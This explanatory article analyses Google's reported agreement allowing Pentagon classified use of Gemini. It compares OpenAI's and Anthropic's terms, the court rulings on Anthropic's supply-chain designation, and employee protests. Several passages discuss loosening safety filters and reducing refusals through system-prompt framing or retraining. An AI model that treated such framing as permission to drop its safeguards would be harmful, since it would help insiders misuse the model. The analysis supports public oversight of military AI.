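A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company had amended its contract to give the Pentagon access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send prompts to a model. The department can presumably now build Gemini into its existing tools as well as give staff a chat page.

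The more contentious terms come from the person who described the contract to The Information.

| Reported term | Who supports it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini may be used for classified work | A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson | Both sides confirmed it |
| "Any lawful government purpose" | The Information's source; a second unnamed source, who told Axios "all lawful use" | Good; the Pentagon's own announcement has the similar phrase "lawful operational use" |
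| Not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The Information's source; the BBC reported similar limits | Fairly good, though the exact wording matters |
| No veto for Google over lawful operations | The Information's source | Weak |
| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters on request | The Information's source | Weak |

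The last two terms matter most for Google's safeguards. Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use. The word "seems" suggests he hadn't read the contract, so his statement adds little to the original report.

A spokesperson for Google's public-sector division called the deal an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder. The original $200 million contract dates from July 2025, so the spokesperson probably meant a later addition, perhaps the one that put Gemini on GenAI.mil in December.

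The text of Google's agreement may still become public. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The pages include OpenAI's agreement for classified networks. In September, the outlet was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies (Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

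### What "lawful" covers

The phrase "any lawful government purpose" leaves the limits on use to laws outside the contract. In war, the main limits come from the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply to the attack, whatever software helped plan it. An officer can therefore lawfully ask Gemini to suggest targets, as long as the attacks that follow comply.

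No US statute generally bans autonomous weapons. The department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review if the military need is urgent.

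The department can also rewrite the directive. Because the directive is a policy, an officer who ignored it might face discipline without having broken a law. It is therefore uncertain whether "lawful" in Google's contract requires following the directive.

Surveillance law has similar gaps. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restricts wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the country. But US law has no general definition of "mass surveillance", and agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. If an analyst combined millions of purchased records with public posts and asked Gemini who had attended a series of protests, many people would call that mass surveillance, but government lawyers might conclude that each step was legal.

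Those lawyers' decision would usually be final, because anyone who wanted to challenge a classified use in court would first have to find out about it.

### "Not intended for"

A contractual prohibition creates a duty. If the department had promised not to use Gemini for mass surveillance and then used it that way, Google could claim a breach and perhaps stop the service. A statement that the system "is not intended for" such use only records the parties' intent. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) describes the limits as recommendations the government does not have to follow, and legal experts cited by The Decoder considered the safety clauses toothless.

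The statement may still have some practical value. An official who wanted the department to use the product against its stated purpose would have to explain why, and an inspector general could cite the statement in an investigation. Google could also cite it after a scandal to argue that the department had misused its model.

Google seems to have asked for stricter limits at first. Drawing on Reuters' coverage, Host (2026) reported in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* that Google's proposed wording in mid-April would have restricted domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "without a human in the loop". A human in the loop normally has to approve an action before the machine takes it, a stricter standard than "appropriate human oversight". "Domestic surveillance" also covers more than "domestic mass surveillance". If both reports are accurate, Google accepted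 weaker limits on both points within two weeks, but journalists may have paraphrased the same clause in different ways.

The contract's wording is also ambiguous. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" might apply only to autonomous weapons, or to mass surveillance too. If it applies to both, a mass surveillance program with appropriate human oversight would be consistent with the contract. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. The Decoder reported that a Google spokesperson opposed using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

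According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the BBC's account of the weapons clause includes target selection, which makes it a little more reassuring. Under that account, an officer who used Gemini to choose targets would need to provide appropriate oversight even if a human pilot dropped the bomb. The department would presumably decide what counts as appropriate.

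### The veto and the safety filters

The agreement reportedly denies Google a veto over lawful operational decisions, so in theory Google might still be able to object to an unlawful one. To do so, it would have to learn what the department was doing and then contradict the department's lawyers, but it can't see the prompts on an isolated network.

Google may retain a slower form of influence. The reported terms don't require it to keep selling newer models to the Pentagon, so it could let the agreement end unless the full contract says otherwise. The Pentagon would probably keep using the copies it had for as long as the contract allowed, and perhaps longer on an air-gapped system.

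The duty to adjust safety settings could mean several things. One is loosening a filter, which is quick but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of an intelligence unit's requests and Gemini refuses 10% of the rest. The unit gets answers to 72% of its requests (0.8 × 0.9). Removing the filter would raise that to at most 92%, and probably less, since Gemini would refuse many of the requests that the filter used to block.

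Google could reduce the remaining refusals by changing the instructions the model receives before each conversation, for example by stating that the users are authorized military analysts. If that wasn't enough, it could retrain the model. The reported term covers "safety settings and filters", which most naturally means software around the model. TradingPedia's broader description, "safety mechanisms", might include retraining.

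The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. A medical unit preparing for a nerve agent attack needs detailed answers about nerve agents, and a model trained for the public may refuse to give them. But fewer refusals would also help an insider who wanted to use such an agent.

Retraining would also blur the distinction Google drew between giving the Pentagon access to existing models and building custom ones. A version of Gemini that Google trained to refuse the Pentagon less often would be hard to describe as an ordinary commercial model.

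### How OpenAI's terms compare

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, two months before Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) compares the two deals and notes that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. If both accounts are right, OpenAI, unlike Google, can refuse to loosen a filter.

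OpenAI's published surveillance clause is also more specific. According to OpenAI, the department understands it to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This addresses the data-broker problem. But the word "deliberate" might still allow the department to collect Americans' data incidentally while watching foreigners.

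The permitted uses may differ less than these clauses suggest. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argued that OpenAI's deal allows anything the government considers legal, even though the company claimed it had secured red lines on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans.

The same article shows that the Pentagon has been interested in changing the models themselves. A contract document the government released in the lawsuit describes "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was the Pentagon's draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said it was not final.

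OpenAI's denial is plausible, since companies often strike out terms in a customer's first draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was labeled a draft. The contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of it. Whether or not the language was final, someone at the Pentagon apparently wanted a model that rarely refuses, and may have asked Google for the same thing. The department's later denial covered only its contracts with OpenAI.

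| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Any lawful government purpose | Any use the government considers lawful, on The Intercept's reading | Rejected a term allowing all lawful uses |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance is "not intended" | No deliberate tracking, including with purchased data | Wanted a ban on mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight | OpenAI claims a red line | Wanted a ban on fully autonomous ones |
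| Control of safety mechanisms | Google must help adjust them on request | OpenAI claims full discretion | No agreement |
| Main evidence | One unnamed source for most terms | The company's statements and redacted documents | Court records and both sides' statements |
| Outcome | Classified agreement in April 2026 | Classified agreement in February 2026 | Supply-chain risk designation in March 2026 |

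### Anthropic's refusal and the two court rulings

Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed in February over the two bans in the table. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. The government had mostly reserved that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

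Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco threw out the first designation. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and exceeded its statutory authority, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government's technical case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In it, Michael assumed that Anthropic kept hidden access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later dropped.

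On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which governs that designation, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whereas the law in the California case concerns an "adversary". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the department didn't have to show bad intent, and that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterward. The dissenting judge thought the Act also required malice.

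The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department argued that people could die if a model stopped following instructions during an operation. The court found that concern reasonable, although Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) pointed out.

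This reasoning could apply to Gemini, which also has trained refusals. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Google's main protection against a similar designation may therefore be that it accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google signed before the appeals court ruled, but it had already seen what happened to a company that refused. If Google declined to loosen a filter, the Pentagon could now cite a court decision that treats a model's refusals as a security risk.

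The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

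Even if Anthropic won its case completely, it wouldn't get its Pentagon business back. Judge Lin said the department may choose another supplier, and a government lawyer said in July that the department planned to stop using Anthropic's products completely by 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

### The Pentagon's reasons

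The department mainly argues that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Unlike a vendor, elected leaders and their appointees answer for those decisions. The point has some support among critics of military AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that corporations make determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including those about the guardrails on a state's military use. She was also alarmed by the idea of a model with few refusals, which she took to mean little or no safeguards.

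The department's argument holds only if the law is adequate. Where the law sets no rule, as with much purchased data, a contract may be the only written limit.

Officials also wanted more than one supplier. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing". Michael said depending on a single company would have been irresponsible, and that the department had looked for others after learning that its partner didn't want to work with it on the department's terms (San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*).

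Having several suppliers protects the military if one has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws. It also weakens each company's bargaining position. If Google refused to adjust a filter, the department could move the work to OpenAI or xAI, provided those models were good enough and available on the same network.

In November Michael justified excluding Anthropic by telling CNBC that its terms of service rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many of the department's suppliers (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those limits go well beyond the two restrictions at the center of the dispute. He may have been describing Anthropic's general terms for customers, or the negotiations may have covered more than either side had made public.

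### The employees' letter

While Google was negotiating, hundreds of its employees signed an open letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that Google's representatives couldn't know how the military was using the technology on classified systems, so the only way to avoid association with serious harm was "to reject any classified workloads". This demand goes further than the bans Anthropic asked for. It follows from the employees' argument, since Google couldn't enforce a ban if it couldn't detect violations.

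The lowest reported number of signatures is 560, while The Decoder reported more than 600 and Android Authority counted over 700 on 29 April. Most likely, people kept signing as the news spread and each outlet used the latest total it had. Reports in October that "roughly 600" employees had signed, such as Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, probably repeat an earlier figure. The best estimate of the final total is "more than 700", although neither Google nor an independent organization has published a check of the names.

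Google made the deal despite the letter. Mint reported that a DeepMind safety researcher who left in June later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such an agreement. If he is right, the managers either changed their minds or didn't control the decision. Biddle reported that Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, stopped working the day after the announcement by taking sick leave and holiday.

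### After the signing

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with Google and several other companies. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists six besides Google: SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Other early reports included Google and gave a total of seven, while the department's own list has eight because it also includes Oracle. Some of the eight had already worked on classified systems for years.

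Legislation on military AI had stalled in Congress when Google signed, according to Axios, which warned that contracts could remain open to loopholes without new laws. Lawmakers had earlier required the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report annually on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. These requirements don't restrict what the military may do with a model like Gemini. In October, journalists covering the DeepMind resignations still described the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as terms of Google's contract, which suggests that Congress had not written them into law.

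A statute would have advantages over a contract. Congress could define mass surveillance, specify when a person must approve a target, and apply the same rules to every vendor, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching suppliers. Secrecy would still make violations hard to detect, but inspectors general and the intelligence committees can see classified information that Google may not.

There is little public evidence of how the military has used Gemini on classified networks. Google Cloud claimed in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini at Impact Level 6 and at the Top Secret level, EconoTimes reported. That was three months before Gemini became generally available on air-gapped systems, and the claim doesn't show that any customer had used it at those levels. Stanley's statement that Gemini saves "thousands of man hours on a weekly basis" came within days of the signing, so he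 was probably describing unclassified work on GenAI.mil.

Reporting on Claude has been more specific. According to CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support US operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. The public learned of this only through the press and might not hear about similar use of Gemini, which is a reason not to assume that Gemini is unused.

Google's engineers may learn something about military use through other parts of the company's contract. Biddle found that all four 2025 agreements, including Google's, contain an information-sharing provision. According to the AI Now Institute, they also require the companies to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the department. These exercises could give Google's specialists regular chances to warn officials about a model's weaknesses, but they would not reveal individual prompts. It isn't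 clear whether the same provisions apply to the classified amendment.

Google has not disclosed who reviewed that amendment under its AI Principles or what they concluded. It also has not disclosed whether anyone used the Frontier Safety Framework to reassess the residual risk of running Gemini on a network where the customer may ask for looser filters.
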